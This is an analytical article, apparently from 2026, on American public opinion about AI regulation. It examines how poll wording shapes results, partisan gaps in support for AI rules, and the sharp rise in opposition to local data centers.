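Forced choices like these reduce agreement bias because there is no single statement to say yes to, but the results depend heavily on how the two options are written. The institute's most lopsided result, 78% for mandatory standards against 8% for no regulation, came from a question that said the standards would prevent AI from helping to make bioweapons or escaping human control, while the other option left all responsibility for illegal activity with users. The AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* reports that people in states with competitive Senate races preferred guardrails to no regulation by 81% to 6%, but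 even Trump does not support having no regulation.

Two other pairs of options are closer to the actual dispute. The scheme in Trump's June executive order is voluntary, but 65% of the institute's respondents preferred a required review, while 22% preferred a voluntary one. Among voters aged 18 to 34, only 50% preferred the required review. Sacks warned against treating AI models like new drugs, but 68% preferred a formal review of that kind, while 20% preferred a lighter approach. Both leads are large, though smaller than 78% to 8%.

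The institute's respondents were volunteers from online panels, so its margin of error of ±4.2 points doesn't mean what it would for a random sample. In 2023 the institute had YouGov repeat some of its questions and got similar answers, which is somewhat reassuring, though YouGov's respondents are also volunteers.

Engagious tested whole arguments. Its respondents heard a script in favor of AI safety and a "techno-optimistic" script against it, and many did not believe the second script's claims about dramatic improvements in health. Engagious called the arguments in that script weak, so the responses are a poor guide to how people would react to a strong case for fast AI, such as Trump's argument about China.

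### An experiment with invented proposals

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) avoided some of these problems with a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between invented proposals whose features vary at random. In December 2025 the survey company Dynata ran the experiment with 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, including 2,012 Americans. These respondents too came from online panels.

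Each proposal had three features, and each feature had two versions, which makes eight possible proposals. Everyone judged nine pairs: three about AI in the workplace, three about policing and three about warfare. Before each set, respondents read a short text on the benefits and risks of AI in that area. They then picked one proposal from each pair and rated both on a scale from 1 to 7. This is one such pair:

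| | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| What the rules would strengthen | People's safety against AI harms | Technological innovation in AI |
| Who would develop them | Government authorities | Technology firms |
| Where they would apply | National level | International level |

Suppose someone picks Proposal 1. They may care about safety, distrust technology firms or dislike international rules, and one choice can't reveal which. But the experiment included about 128,000 pairs with the features randomly mixed. Lundgren and Tallberg could therefore take every proposal that aimed at safety, whatever its other features, and work out how often people chose it:

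share for safety = times people chose a safety proposal / times a safety proposal appeared

Across the seven countries, the gap between safety and innovation was about 12 points, or about 56% for safety and 44% for innovation. If the aim made no difference, each share would be 50%. People also preferred government to technology firms and international rules to national ones, but by only about 3 points each.

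The 12 points understate how often safety won a direct contest. In three-sevenths of the pairs both proposals had the same aim, so safety could not gain or lose. Leaving those pairs out gives

0.56 = (3/7 × 0.50) + (4/7 × *s*), so *s* ≈ 0.60

where *s* is the share of contests between safety and innovation that safety won. In the pair above, Proposal 1 gains a little from government authority and loses about as much from being national, so on the seven-country averages it should win about 60% of the time.

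Americans, Britons and Germans had among the strongest preferences for safety, and Americans preferred government to technology firms. That fits Verasight's finding that 43% of Americans thought the AI industry's own proposals for regulation were mainly meant to benefit the companies, while 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public. Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules, while Chinese respondents preferred national ones.

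The 60% to 40% preference for safety is clear, but much narrower than Gallup's 80% to 9%. Careless answers may explain part of the gap, since random clicking pulls every result toward 50%. Among American respondents, 43.5% failed a check that told them to tick only "Radio" and "TikTok" in a list of news sources. Across all countries, people chose the proposal shown first 55.8% of the time. But the preference for safety was only slightly stronger among those who passed the check, so carelessness can't explain most of the gap.

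The wording probably matters more. Gallup's respondents had to accept fewer safety rules to get faster AI. In the conjoint experiment, "technological innovation" was the purpose of a regulation, with no suggestion that anyone would be less safe as a result, and quite a lot of people choose innovation when it is presented that way.

The experiment is a limited test of the American argument. Neither proposal mentioned China, respondents could not choose to have no regulation, and they didn't have to believe that more safety would mean less innovation. Lundgren and Tallberg measured what people want rules to achieve, which is not quite the same as what they would give up for them.

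Among people with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs, the preference for safety over innovation was about 8.5 points smaller than among people with none of these. The people who write AI laws, and most of the people who lobby them, belong to the first group.

### Saying yes and paying

Even a well-designed question about costs is hypothetical. People often say they would pay more for something, such as cleaner electricity, than they actually pay when the bill arrives. Economists call this hypothetical bias. Saying yes in a survey makes respondents feel responsible without requiring them to give up anything else the money could have bought.

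AI rules are especially prone to this because their downsides are hard to picture. "Slower AI development" might mean a chatbot that improves a little less each year, which few people would notice, or a cancer drug that arrives two years late. Americans are most hopeful about AI in medical research, so a question about delayed treatments would be a much harder test of their support than one about slower development. So would a question that included a price in dollars.

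The bias can also work in the other direction. Someone who expresses little concern about the risks of AI in a survey may demand strict rules after a serious accident, and be willing to give up almost anything for them.

We don't know how much support would survive a real bill, but the polls show how many supporters each majority could lose. Gallup's 80% would fall to half if three in eight supporters changed their minds. Among non-MAGA Trump voters, 54% chose safety even if it meant China moving ahead, and that majority would disappear if about one in thirteen of them changed their minds.

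## How far Democrats and Republicans agree

The May press release from the Annenberg Public Policy Center calls the demand for AI regulation "bipartisan". That can mean that most people in each party hold a view, that the parties barely differ on it, or that voters don't associate the issue with either party. The survey supports the claim about majorities, more clearly in the summer than in the spring, but the gap between the parties is not small. Its evidence that voters don't associate the issue with either party is weaker than it looks, though other polls also suggest they don't.

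### A majority in each party

| The government's efforts to regulate AI | Too little | About the right amount | Too much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats, spring | 77% | 14% | 9% |
| Republicans, spring | 53% | 39% | 7% |
| Democrats, summer | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Republicans, summer | 58% | 31% | 9% |

In the spring, 53% of Republicans said "too little", which was not statistically distinguishable from half, though the press release claimed a Republican majority. The summer figure of 58% is better evidence of a majority, because its margin of error of about ±5.5 points puts the true figure between roughly 52% and 64%.

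Nearly the same Republicans answered both waves, so the waves only weakly confirm each other. However, an earlier poll found something similar. Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* reports that 54% of Republicans and 66% of Democrats supported strict government regulation of AI in April 2025.

In both parties, more people expected AI to have a negative effect on the country than a positive one, though pessimists were not a majority in either. In the summer, 41% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans expected a negative effect, while 15% of Democrats and 22% of Republicans expected a positive one.

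### The independents who changed without being asked again

According to the May topline from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 72% of independents said in the spring that the government had done too little. The center's August topline gives 61% for the same question in the same interviews, because the center had changed who counted as an independent.

The May document has 115 independents, and its three party groups total 1,280 people, 50 short of the full sample. The August document counts people who gave no party as independents, raising their number to 162. It also has eight more Democrats and nine fewer Republicans, so some people must have moved between groups.

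If everyone is counted equally, about 83 of the original 115 independents said "too little", compared with about 99 of the new 162. The reclassification added 47 people to the group, but only about 16 more who gave that answer. The figures for Democrats and Republicans stayed at 77% and 53%, because a few dozen people make little difference to a group of more than 500.

Independents appear to side with Democrats on AI regulation in the May figures but are closer to Republicans in the August figures. The May document also shows independents as the most pessimistic group about AI's effect on the country, at 52%, while the August document puts them at 42%, between the two parties. Readers could not have anticipated these differences from the margin of error.

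Even the gap between the main parties depends somewhat on the definition. According to the May document, Democrats were 12 points more likely than Republicans in the spring to expect AI to have a negative effect on the country, but the August document gives that gap as 7 points.

### The parties differ over whether the government has done enough

Democrats were 24 points more likely than Republicans to say "too little" in the spring and 22 points in the summer. ScienceBlog wrongly reported that the party gap on AI regulation "shrinks to almost nothing".

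Republicans were no more likely than Democrats to say the government had done too much. The disagreement is over whether it has done enough. Only a small minority of Republicans want less regulation than there is now, at least among those who answered this question literally.

Democrats' greater pessimism about AI explains only about 4 points of the roughly 24-point gap between the parties in the share saying "too little". That is how large the gap would be if people who expected the same effect from AI had answered at the same national rate, whatever their party. The other 20 points arise because Democrats and Republicans who expect similar things from AI judge the government differently.

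The obvious reason is that a Republican was running the government. Pew asked about confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively in 2024, when Joe Biden was president, and again in February 2026. Gottfried and colleagues report the share of each party, including people who lean toward it, who had little or no confidence.

| Little or no confidence in | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 |
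|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 70% | 61% | 54% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 53% | 59% | 65% |

In 2024 Republicans were 16 points more likely than Democrats to lack confidence in the government, but by 2026 Democrats were 13 points more likely than Republicans to lack it. Settled views on the role of government would not reverse in under two years, so many people were probably judging the president. Some of the Democrats who told the APPC "too little" might have said "about the right amount" if a Democratic president had done the same things.

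The gaps between the parties are much smaller on questions about a specific rule than on questions that ask people to judge the current government. Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (2026) reports that in the AI Policy Institute's poll, 72% of Democrats and 72% of Republicans supported mandatory safety tests before release. For a guaranteed off switch, the figures were 88% and 83%. Agreement bias may have raised both parties' figures for the off switch, but the question about safety tests, on which the parties didn't differ, asked people whether they supported or opposed a proposal.

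Older differences over regulation remain, however. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) used surveys from 2022 and 2023, when Biden was president, and found Republican officials consistently less supportive of AI regulation. Officials from the two parties were closer on AI's likely effects than on how government should respond, and the APPC found the same pattern among the public. In the summer, Democrats and Republicans were 5 points apart on whether AI would harm the country and 22 points apart on whether the government had done too little.

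The April 2025 poll's researchers described Democrats and Republicans as "of one mind" on regulation despite a 12-point gap. They also found that party had no significant effect once they controlled for traits such as income, age and ideology. That finding doesn't show that the two groups think alike, because ideology is so closely tied to party that controlling for it removes much of the difference between Republicans and Democrats.

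In the spring wave, Democrats and Republicans differed less over who should lead AI regulation than their parties' traditions might suggest. The survey found that 57% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans chose the federal government, while 15% of each party chose the states. More Republicans (37%) than Democrats (28%) were unsure.

### Pace, jobs and the environment

Democrats and Republicans differ about as much over the pace of AI development as over regulation. In AP-NORC's September poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too quickly, according to Labow. The poll's margin of error was ±2.9 points overall and is wider for each party, so the Republican figure could be close to half.

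Democrats were more likely than Republicans to expect harm in all thirteen areas the APPC asked about, by margins ranging from 4 to 21 points.

| Share expecting a negative impact | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental protection and sustainability | 58% | 37% | 21 |
| Employment and jobs | 66% | 50% | 16 |
| The overall US economy | 45% | 30% | 15 |
| Household utility costs | 45% | 31% | 14 |
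| Education and skill development | 46% | 33% | 13 |
| Accuracy of news and information online | 57% | 45% | 12 |
| Government effectiveness and efficiency | 37% | 26% | 11 |
| Movies, music and other creative arts | 49% | 40% | 9 |
| Children's safety online | 66% | 57% | 9 |
| Personal privacy and data security | 74% | 65% | 9 |
| Relations between the US and China | 47% | 40% | 7 |
| Mental health and well-being | 52% | 46% | 6 |
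| Medical research and discoveries | 17% | 13% | 4 |

These figures come from the August topline, and small differences between the party gaps mean little. The parties have fought over the environment, jobs and the economy for decades, but neither has a traditional position on how chatbots affect people's mental health. Majorities of both Democrats and Republicans expected harm to privacy and children's safety, so these are the survey's best candidates for bipartisan concern.

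Employed Democrats were also more likely than employed Republicans to be worried about losing work to AI (50% versus 32%).

When AP-NORC asked what the government should prioritize, similar shares of Democrats and Republicans rated keeping AI under human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation as highly important. Fortune reports that Democrats gave more weight to limiting environmental harm, and Republicans to economic growth and competition with countries like China. So the parties disagree about how much AI will hurt employment but agree that the government should protect workers from it.

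### Would Harris have done better than Trump?

The APPC's evidence that neither party owns AI as a political issue comes from a question asked only in the spring wave. Respondents said whether Kamala Harris would have done a better job, a worse job or about the same on each of eight issues if she were president instead of Donald Trump. The gap below is the share of Democrats who said "better" minus the share of Republicans who did.

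| Issue | Democrats: Harris better | Republicans: Harris better | Gap | Everyone: about the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping middle class families | 88% | 9% | 79 | 12% |
| Health care | 88% | 12% | 76 | 12% |
| Immigration | 85% | 9% | 76 | 7% |
| Inflation | 84% | 8% | 76 | 13% |
| The economy | 84% | 9% | 75 | 11% |
| The situation in Venezuela | 83% | 9% | 74 | 9% |
| Lowering prescription drug costs | 75% | 9% | 66 | 19% |
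| Regulating AI | 73% | 8% | 65 | 24% |

The gap between Democrats and Republicans is smallest on AI regulation, as the press release says, but the gap on drug costs is only one point larger. Each gap has a margin of error of about ±5 points, so the survey can't establish which is smaller. The release compares AI with immigration, inflation and the economy but leaves out drug costs, which makes AI look more unusual than it is.

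The gap between the parties is also a poor measure here. Only 8% to 12% of Republicans said Harris would have done better on any given item, so nearly all the variation in the gap comes from how many Democrats said she would have.

The "about the same" answers are better evidence. On AI, 24% of respondents gave that answer, compared with 19% on drug costs, a difference probably too large to be due to chance. Democrats and Republicans were equally likely to give it on AI (22% of each), whereas on drug costs 20% of Democrats and 15% of Republicans did. But only 1% said they didn't know how Harris would have regulated AI, so some people who had no idea must have chosen "about the same" instead.

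Levendusky called the "relative lack of partisan polarization on AI" striking. In his view, concern about AI is bipartisan, the public "is waiting to see what politicians will do", and either party could benefit by convincing people that it has the right approach.

The agreement between the parties is only relative. Almost three-quarters of Democrats thought Harris would have regulated AI better than Trump, and 68% of Republicans thought she would have done worse. Those answers are polarized by any ordinary standard. However, they may reflect opinions of Harris and Trump more than opinions about AI, since someone who dislikes Trump can easily assume that anybody else would have done better.

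Asking about the parties themselves avoids some of that problem, and the results support Levendusky. In AP-NORC's September poll, 23% trusted the Democratic Party to do a better job on AI, 21% trusted the Republican Party, and 39% trusted neither to do a good job. Ipsos' *Where Republicans and Democrats stand on AI data centers* reports that at least half of each party's supporters were unsure which party's approach to AI they preferred. Only 44% of AP-NORC's respondents picked a party, whereas 75% of the APPC's respondents chose Harris or Trump.

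It is harder to say whether people are "waiting", because those who trust neither party may be open to persuasion or may have given up on politicians altogether. In the same AP-NORC poll, 67% disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, but fewer than a quarter trusted the Democrats more, so his unpopularity on the issue hasn't obviously helped his opponents.

### The parties changed places

Republicans used to be the warier party. *Support for AI Development* (2024), which measured opinion daily, found that Republican support for developing AI overtook Democratic support around the November 2024 election. The paper suggests several possible reasons, including AI's association with Elon Musk and the prospect of Republicans taking power, but its data can't show which are right.

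Democrats' and Republicans' views of AI companies have moved apart since 2024. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the two parties had about the same opinion of these companies in the 2024 Axios Harris rankings, a poll on corporate reputations. By 2026, Democrats' views had become much less favorable and Republicans' views more favorable. The partisan gap in Pew's figures on confidence in companies also grew, from 1 point in 2024 to 12 in 2026. Because the companies are private, this change can't simply reflect approval or disapproval of whoever runs the government. Democrats may have come to see AI companies as allies of the Trump administration.

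Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, offer an account of how this happens. They studied state AI laws passed between 2019 and 2022 and surveyed state legislators, of whom 129 answered out of 7,355 invited. They identify four things that can turn a new issue partisan:

- how politicians define the problem, for example as discrimination or as lost innovation
- what kind of rule they propose
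- which groups get involved
- which existing area of policy the issue becomes part of

In the early years, nobody had settled these questions for AI, so a legislator could present a bill as a technical question about insurance, bring in academics whom both parties trusted, and avoid the usual arguments. Cooperation became harder as lobbying grew more organized, proposals got stricter, and AI became linked to subjects already associated with one party. The survey of legislators is weak evidence because of its low response rate, but this explanation fits the APPC's results, in which the parties differ most on the environment, jobs and the economy.

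Other researchers think the public has already begun to divide by party over AI. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study by Sophie Borwein and colleagues of about 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada. Borwein's team asked how AI would affect prices, product quality and jobs, then used a statistical method to identify four groups of people with similar patterns of answers. People who saw AI as a threat favored rules to delay or stop job losses, while optimists preferred helping workers adapt, for example through retraining. These beliefs tended to line up with existing party divisions, which a politician could exploit. Voters can divide along party lines before they decide which party to trust on AI, so this finding is compatible with neither party owning the issue yet.

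### Do voters follow their leaders?

Most people have little time to study AI policy, so they may adopt the opinion of a politician they trust. Political scientists call that politician's stated position a cue. If cues affect opinion on AI policy, the majority of Republicans who say "too little" could shrink once Trump's opposition to new rules becomes better known.

Researchers could test this by telling a random half of a sample where Trump stands and comparing their answers with the other half's. There doesn't seem to be a published experiment of this kind on AI regulation. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization* is a registered plan for a similar experiment, but it asks people to reflect on their economic or cultural identity and doesn't tell them what any leader thinks.

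*Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking* reports an experiment on other issues in which people tended to follow cues from Trump. Republicans who cared a lot about an issue were less likely to follow him when he took a liberal position on it, but more likely to when he took a conservative one. Opposing regulation is a traditional conservative position, so this evidence suggests that the Republicans who care most about AI might be the easiest for Trump to persuade to oppose regulating it. They could still be less likely to follow him if they see AI as a threat to family or work and regard protecting those things as the conservative position.

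A poll by the campaign group Demand Progress (2025) suggests that linking a bill to Trump may lower Democrats' support for it. When the group asked about a bill to stop states from regulating AI without mentioning a sponsor, 57% of Democrats were against it and 30% were for it. It then told Democrats that the bill came mainly from Trump and some Republicans, and asked whether Democratic leaders should support it. 70% said they should not, and 15% said they should. Trump's name may have caused the change, but everyone heard the questions in the same order, and the second question asked what party leaders should do, not what respondents themselves thought of the bill. Republicans were closely divided on the version with no sponsor, with 47% against and 41% for.

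The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* tested quotations from public figures. Voters agreed most with Pope Leo XIV, who said AI's builders should "cultivate moral discernment" (60%), and next most with the Republican senator Josh Hawley, who said AI was working against "the working man" (44%). They agreed least with the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Each speaker had a different message, so it's unclear how much voters were responding to the speaker rather than the words.

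The APPC's two waves show no sign of Republicans moving towards Trump's position against regulation. The share of Republicans who said there was "too little" regulation rose from 53% to 58%. That rise could be chance, but the share would probably have fallen if Trump had turned Republicans against regulation. His June order on AI security may have made his position less clear.

### Republican politicians don't agree either

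Cues from party leaders work best when the leaders agree, and Republican leaders were divided. After Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws, NOTUS reported that some Republicans thought it was a losing issue and others objected to restricting the states. The White House also pressured Republican state legislators, among others, over their AI laws, according to Michigan Public's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026).

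The split became much more visible in September 2026, after leaders of the main AI companies called for a slowdown. Trump called the danger a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The same day, John Thune, the Senate's Republican leader, said of the most advanced models, "Guardrails there make sense to me" (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI — Trump does not*). Thune wanted a "light touch", but he was working with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a bill that would require developers to guard against catastrophic risks and accept federal oversight.

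More than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the news channel MS NOW that they took the risks seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). Senator Kevin Cramer called the president's stance "the least popular position in America". Hawley had already introduced a bill with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal to create a federal program for evaluating advanced AI. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, defended Trump, saying the hoax was the claim that everyone would be dead in ten years, but he accepted that Congress might "need to do something".

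Democrats were more alarmed about AI than Republicans were, but no more united. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described a split in June between Democrats who wanted to compromise with Republicans and those who wanted sweeping rules. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) reports that by September the proposals ranged from a special Senate committee to a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) with prison terms of up to 20 years. Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, and Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who usually votes with Democrats, proposed the ban.

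Agreement across party lines didn't produce a law. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the Senate's bipartisan talks on AI safety had stalled by 29 September, and that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a joint bill before the election. Most voters in both parties can want the government to do more while their representatives disagree about what it should do.

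## Opposition to data centers near home

Data centers store and process data for people elsewhere, and banks and video services have relied on them for decades. AI companies need many more, because training a large model takes thousands of specialized chips running together, and answering users' questions takes more chips. The chips use a lot of electricity and give off heat, which many centers remove with water.

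Data centers used 4.4% of US electricity in 2023, according to HSToday's *Northern Virginia’s Data Center Alley Processes 70% of Global Internet Traffic*. Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas* (2026) estimates that one megawatt supplies roughly 400 to 900 homes, so a 50-megawatt center draws about as much power as 20,000 to 45,000 homes.

In both waves the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked people whether they supported or opposed "the construction of new data centers in your area". They could also say "neither". Opposition rose from 49% to 61%, and strong opposition from 31% to 44%, while support fell from 21% to 14%. The rise in overall opposition was far larger than chance could explain. Opinions on AI's overall effect and on regulation hardly changed.

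| | Oppose, spring | Oppose, summer | Support, spring | Support, summer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 49% | 61% | 21% | 14% |
| Democrats | 57% | 69% | 16% | 10% |
| Independents | 51% | 53% | 19% | 14% |
| Republicans | 39% | 54% | 28% | 19% |
| Aged 18–29 | 58% | 70% | 10% | 8% |
| Aged 30–49 | 52% | 60% | 19% | 14% |
| Aged 50–64 | 45% | 58% | 23% | 17% |
| Aged 65+ | 41% | 57% | 33% | 17% |
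| Non-users of AI | 53% | 64% | 18% | 11% |
| Light users | 48% | 60% | 19% | 14% |
| Heavy users | 48% | 60% | 26% | 17% |

Opposition rose most among Republicans and people aged 65 and over, who had been the least opposed in the spring. Support for new data centers in the oldest group fell from a third in the spring to a sixth by the summer.

The August press release from the Annenberg Public Policy Center says that majorities of Republicans and independents opposed data centers near their homes. The summer wave's margins of error, about ±5.6 points for Republicans and ±10 for independents, are too large to establish either majority. Other organizations' national polls do find that most Republicans oppose local data centers. Texas may be an exception, since the Texas Politics Project (2026) found in August that 45% of the state's Republican voters supported a data center in their community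 and 43% opposed one.

### Why Gallup found 71% and the APPC 49%

Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that 71% opposed local construction in a survey from 2 to 18 March, while the APPC's spring wave was still in the field. About 27% were in favor, which leaves almost nobody in between. In the APPC's survey, 30% chose "neither". Leaving them out gives

49 / (49 + 21) = 70%

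which is almost exactly Gallup's figure. A reader who compared Gallup's 71% in March with the APPC's 61% in the summer would conclude that opposition had fallen.

If the two polls were otherwise equivalent, making the neutral group choose a side would add 22 points to opposition and only 6 to support, so most people who said "neither" were probably leaning toward opposition.

The neutral answer doesn't explain the whole difference between the polls, though. In Gallup's survey 48% were *strongly* opposed, compared with 31% in the APPC's, and people with strong objections have little reason to choose "neither". Gallup asked about data centers for AI, whereas the APPC asked only about "data centers", and mentioning AI seems to make them less popular. Gallup also found no meaningful difference in total opposition between young and old, while the APPC found a gap of 17 points.

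Later polls vary even more, and two conducted during the same week of August differed by 29 percentage points. Heatmap Pro, part of a climate and energy news company, surveyed 2,045 registered voters by text message about a new data center near where they live, and 75% were opposed. NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026) describes the results. Public First, a polling company, surveyed 2,007 adults online about ten kinds of local development, from housing to wind farms. ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026) reports that 46% opposed a data center and 26% supported one.

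The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that wants more data centers built, got a low figure for opposition in its poll. The 28% of respondents who took no side are a more likely reason than bias, since ITIF advertised the result as proof of how unpopular data centers are. Respondents also saw data centers in a list with shopping malls and train stations, which may have made them seem more ordinary.

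Two other pollsters let respondents choose a middle answer. Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* reports that 63% of voters were opposed and 10% were neutral in July. The *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), from the University of Virginia's National Security Institute, found about 65% opposed in a June survey of more than 3,200 adults, who could answer "no opinion".

| Poll | Date | Oppose | Support | Opposed, among those who took a side |
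|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emerson College Polling | December 2025 | 42% | 33% | 56% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | February–March 2026 | 49% | 21% | 70% |
| Gallup | March | 71% | 27% | 72% |
| National Security Institute | June | 65% | about 18% | about 78% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June–July | 61% | 14% | 81% |
| Emerson College Polling | July | 63% | 27% | 70% |
| ITIF | August | 46% | 26% | 64% |
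| Texas Politics Project (Texas only) | August | 57% | 30% | 66% |

The spring polls agree in the last column but the summer ones don't, so no single percentage can be relied on as the true level of opposition. The upward trend is much clearer, because several pollsters repeated their own questions. Heatmap's figure for opposition rose from 42% in August 2025 to 51% in February 2026, 70% in May and 75% in August. Emerson's rose 21 points between December and July. These pollsters didn't use the APPC's panel, so the rise the APPC found can't simply be an effect of interviewing the same people twice.

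Heatmap's series also suggests that the change was fastest between February and May. In Texas, opposition held steady between June and August. Much of the rise in the APPC's data therefore probably happened before its summer interviews began.

### Electricity bills

Americans started blaming data centers for their electricity bills at about the time they turned against building them. Heatmap's *Americans Now Blame Data Centers for Their Rising Power Bills* (2026) describes its May poll of 4,118 registered voters, who rated about a dozen possible causes of higher prices. More than half blamed new data centers "a lot", up from 28% the previous August. Data centers rose from near the bottom of the list to the top.

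The groups that most often blamed data centers were similar to those that most often opposed them. Among voters aged 18 to 34, 67% blamed them a lot, compared with 44% of those over 65. Among Democrats, 62% did, compared with 45% of Republicans outside Trump's MAGA movement and 40% of those in it.

Data centers are only partly to blame for rising electricity prices. Prices rose 6.1% in the year to April 2026, nearly double the overall inflation rate, but they had already risen 21% in the two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Heatmap points to the cost of replacing an aging grid and, in the West, of wildfire insurance and burying power lines. It finds that data centers have raised prices in a few areas, most clearly in PJM, an electricity market that covers much of the mid-Atlantic and part of the Midwest.

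Electricity customers in seven PJM states help pay to connect data centers to the grid. NationofChange cites an analysis by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, of 130 transmission projects that regulators in those states approved in 2024 solely to connect private data centers. The projects cost about $4.3 billion, and more than 95% of that went into general charges that all customers pay.

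The timing fits the idea that high bills turned people against data centers, but people who dislike data centers for other reasons will also be quick to blame them for high bills. Polls that test how people respond to specific offers or promises are better evidence. Echelon Insights' *August 2026 Verified Voter Omnibus* (2026) reports that likely voters favored banning data centers near them by 52% to 33%, but preferred allowing them when the question included offers on electricity rates, property taxes and other matters. The Rainey Center, a right-leaning policy group, found that voters became more supportive when they heard about promises such as the Ratepayer Protection Pledge. In this voluntary agreement, backed by Trump, large technology companies promise to pay the full cost of connecting their data centers to the grid.

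Higher electricity bills are probably not the only reason people object. The National Security Institute asked people who didn't support a local data center how large a one-time tax rebate would have to be to change their answer. The median answer was $10,000, and 22% would accept only payments above $1 million. An extra $20 a month on an electricity bill would take more than 40 years to add up to $10,000. However, the offer was hypothetical, and respondents may have been bargaining.

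The APPC asked about AI's effect on utility costs only in the spring, so its survey can't show how much those costs contributed to the rise.

### Water, noise and land

When Gallup asked opponents in April to explain their reasons in their own words, they mentioned resources more often than money. Half mentioned the resources data centers use, with 18% naming water and 18% energy. About one in five mentioned local quality of life, such as traffic or the loss of land for other uses, and a similar share mentioned economic harm, including higher bills. Pollution, including noise, was mentioned by 16%.

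Gallup's March survey also fits the environmental explanation better. Among people worried about the quality of the environment, 78% opposed a local data center, compared with 52% of those who weren't worried. The gap was much smaller for worry about the supply and price of energy, with 73% of worried people opposed and 65% of the rest. But Gallup did these interviews when the share of people blaming data centers for their energy bills had only begun to climb, and a similar survey in August might have found a wider gap on energy.

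The ranking of reasons depends on how pollsters ask about them. The University of Virginia researchers also let people answer in their own words, and opponents most often used "water", "resources" and "environment". In an April poll for Climate Power, a group that campaigns on climate change, voters compared pairs of data center problems and picked the more worrying one. Voters chose utility costs in 64% of the pairs that included them and energy consumption in 59%, according to Climate Power's *POLLING MEMO*. People may think of water more readily but worry more about bills once someone mentions them.

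Most opponents probably have several objections. When the National Security Institute listed five considerations, including local resources, the local economy and AI development, nearly 80% of opponents said all five had influenced them.

Whether a data center threatens the water supply depends on where it is. *Data Center Expansion in Virginia*, by Pinheiro Privette, Cai and colleagues, finds that data centers account for a fairly small share of the water taken statewide, especially compared with power plants and the largest city systems. But their demand is increasingly concentrated in certain places, so the statewide share doesn't show the risk to a town whose wells supply a data center.

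### Is it the building or the AI?

People oppose data centers near their homes much more than they oppose most other large buildings. In Public First's August poll, 44% supported a new warehouse in their community and 23% opposed one, almost the reverse of the figures for a data center. Even a power plant had slightly more supporters than opponents. Gallup found that 71% opposed a local data center, while 53% opposed a local nuclear plant. Opposition to a nuclear plant had not exceeded 63% since Gallup began asking in 2001.

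Seb Wride, Public First's head of research, thinks the difference is AI. He argues that data center developers have been drawn into an "otherwise intangible argument about how fast to move on AI". Few people get to vote on a new AI model, but residents can object at a zoning meeting to the building it will run in. The best evidence for this is a question in which Public First varied the stated purpose of a facility.

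| "Build more of this in America?" | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers for online banking, video streaming and photo storage | 42% | 24% |
| Data centers for government data | 37% | 26% |
| Offices for a new AI laboratory | 34% | 29% |
| Data centers for training AI models | 31% | 33% |

Net support (support minus opposition) was 20 points higher for a banking data center than for an AI one, though the two look much alike from the outside. In the youngest age group, 41% of adults supported a banking data center and 25% opposed it, while 31% supported an AI data center and 38% opposed it.

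Researchers at the University of Virginia reached a similar conclusion from a randomized experiment comparing data centers with warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills. The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) reports that people seemed to weigh the pros and cons of the other facilities, but to judge the whole AI industry when considering a data center.

In Public First's poll, 46% opposed a data center in their own community, while 33% opposed building more of them in America, even for training AI. The two questions also differed in other ways, but at least some people seem to accept data centers as long as they are built somewhere else.

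The APPC's Matthew Levendusky disagrees that the opposition is a case of "not in my backyard". His reason, reported in WHYY's *Opposition to data center construction is rising sharply, survey says* (2026), is that people near proposed sites and people far from them are equally opposed. But the APPC asked everyone about new data centers "in your area", so even people far from any proposed site were asked about one close to home. A better test would ask the same person about a data center nearby and one in another state.

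A survey by the consultancy Milltown Partners also found that proximity wasn't the main reason for opposition, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Survey Finds AI Skepticism Is Fueling Opposition* (2026). However, people are poor judges of how close they live to a data center. Fortune's *Data center opposition goes national despite only 8 percent living near one* (2026) reports that 23% thought there might be one near their home, including 8% who were sure. But the Pew Research Center calculates that 38% of Americans live within five miles of one.

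Wride also said that the rapid growth in opposition reflected "growing concern about AI in general", but the APPC's results don't fit that explanation well. Between the spring and the summer, the share of Republicans who expected AI to harm the country went from 38% to 36%, while their opposition to data centers rose 15 points. Among people aged 65 and over, pessimism went from 32% to 30%, while opposition rose 16 points. Gallup did find more people saying AI does more harm than good in 2026 than in 2025, so concern may have grown over a longer period, but that growth can't explain the jump the APPC measured.

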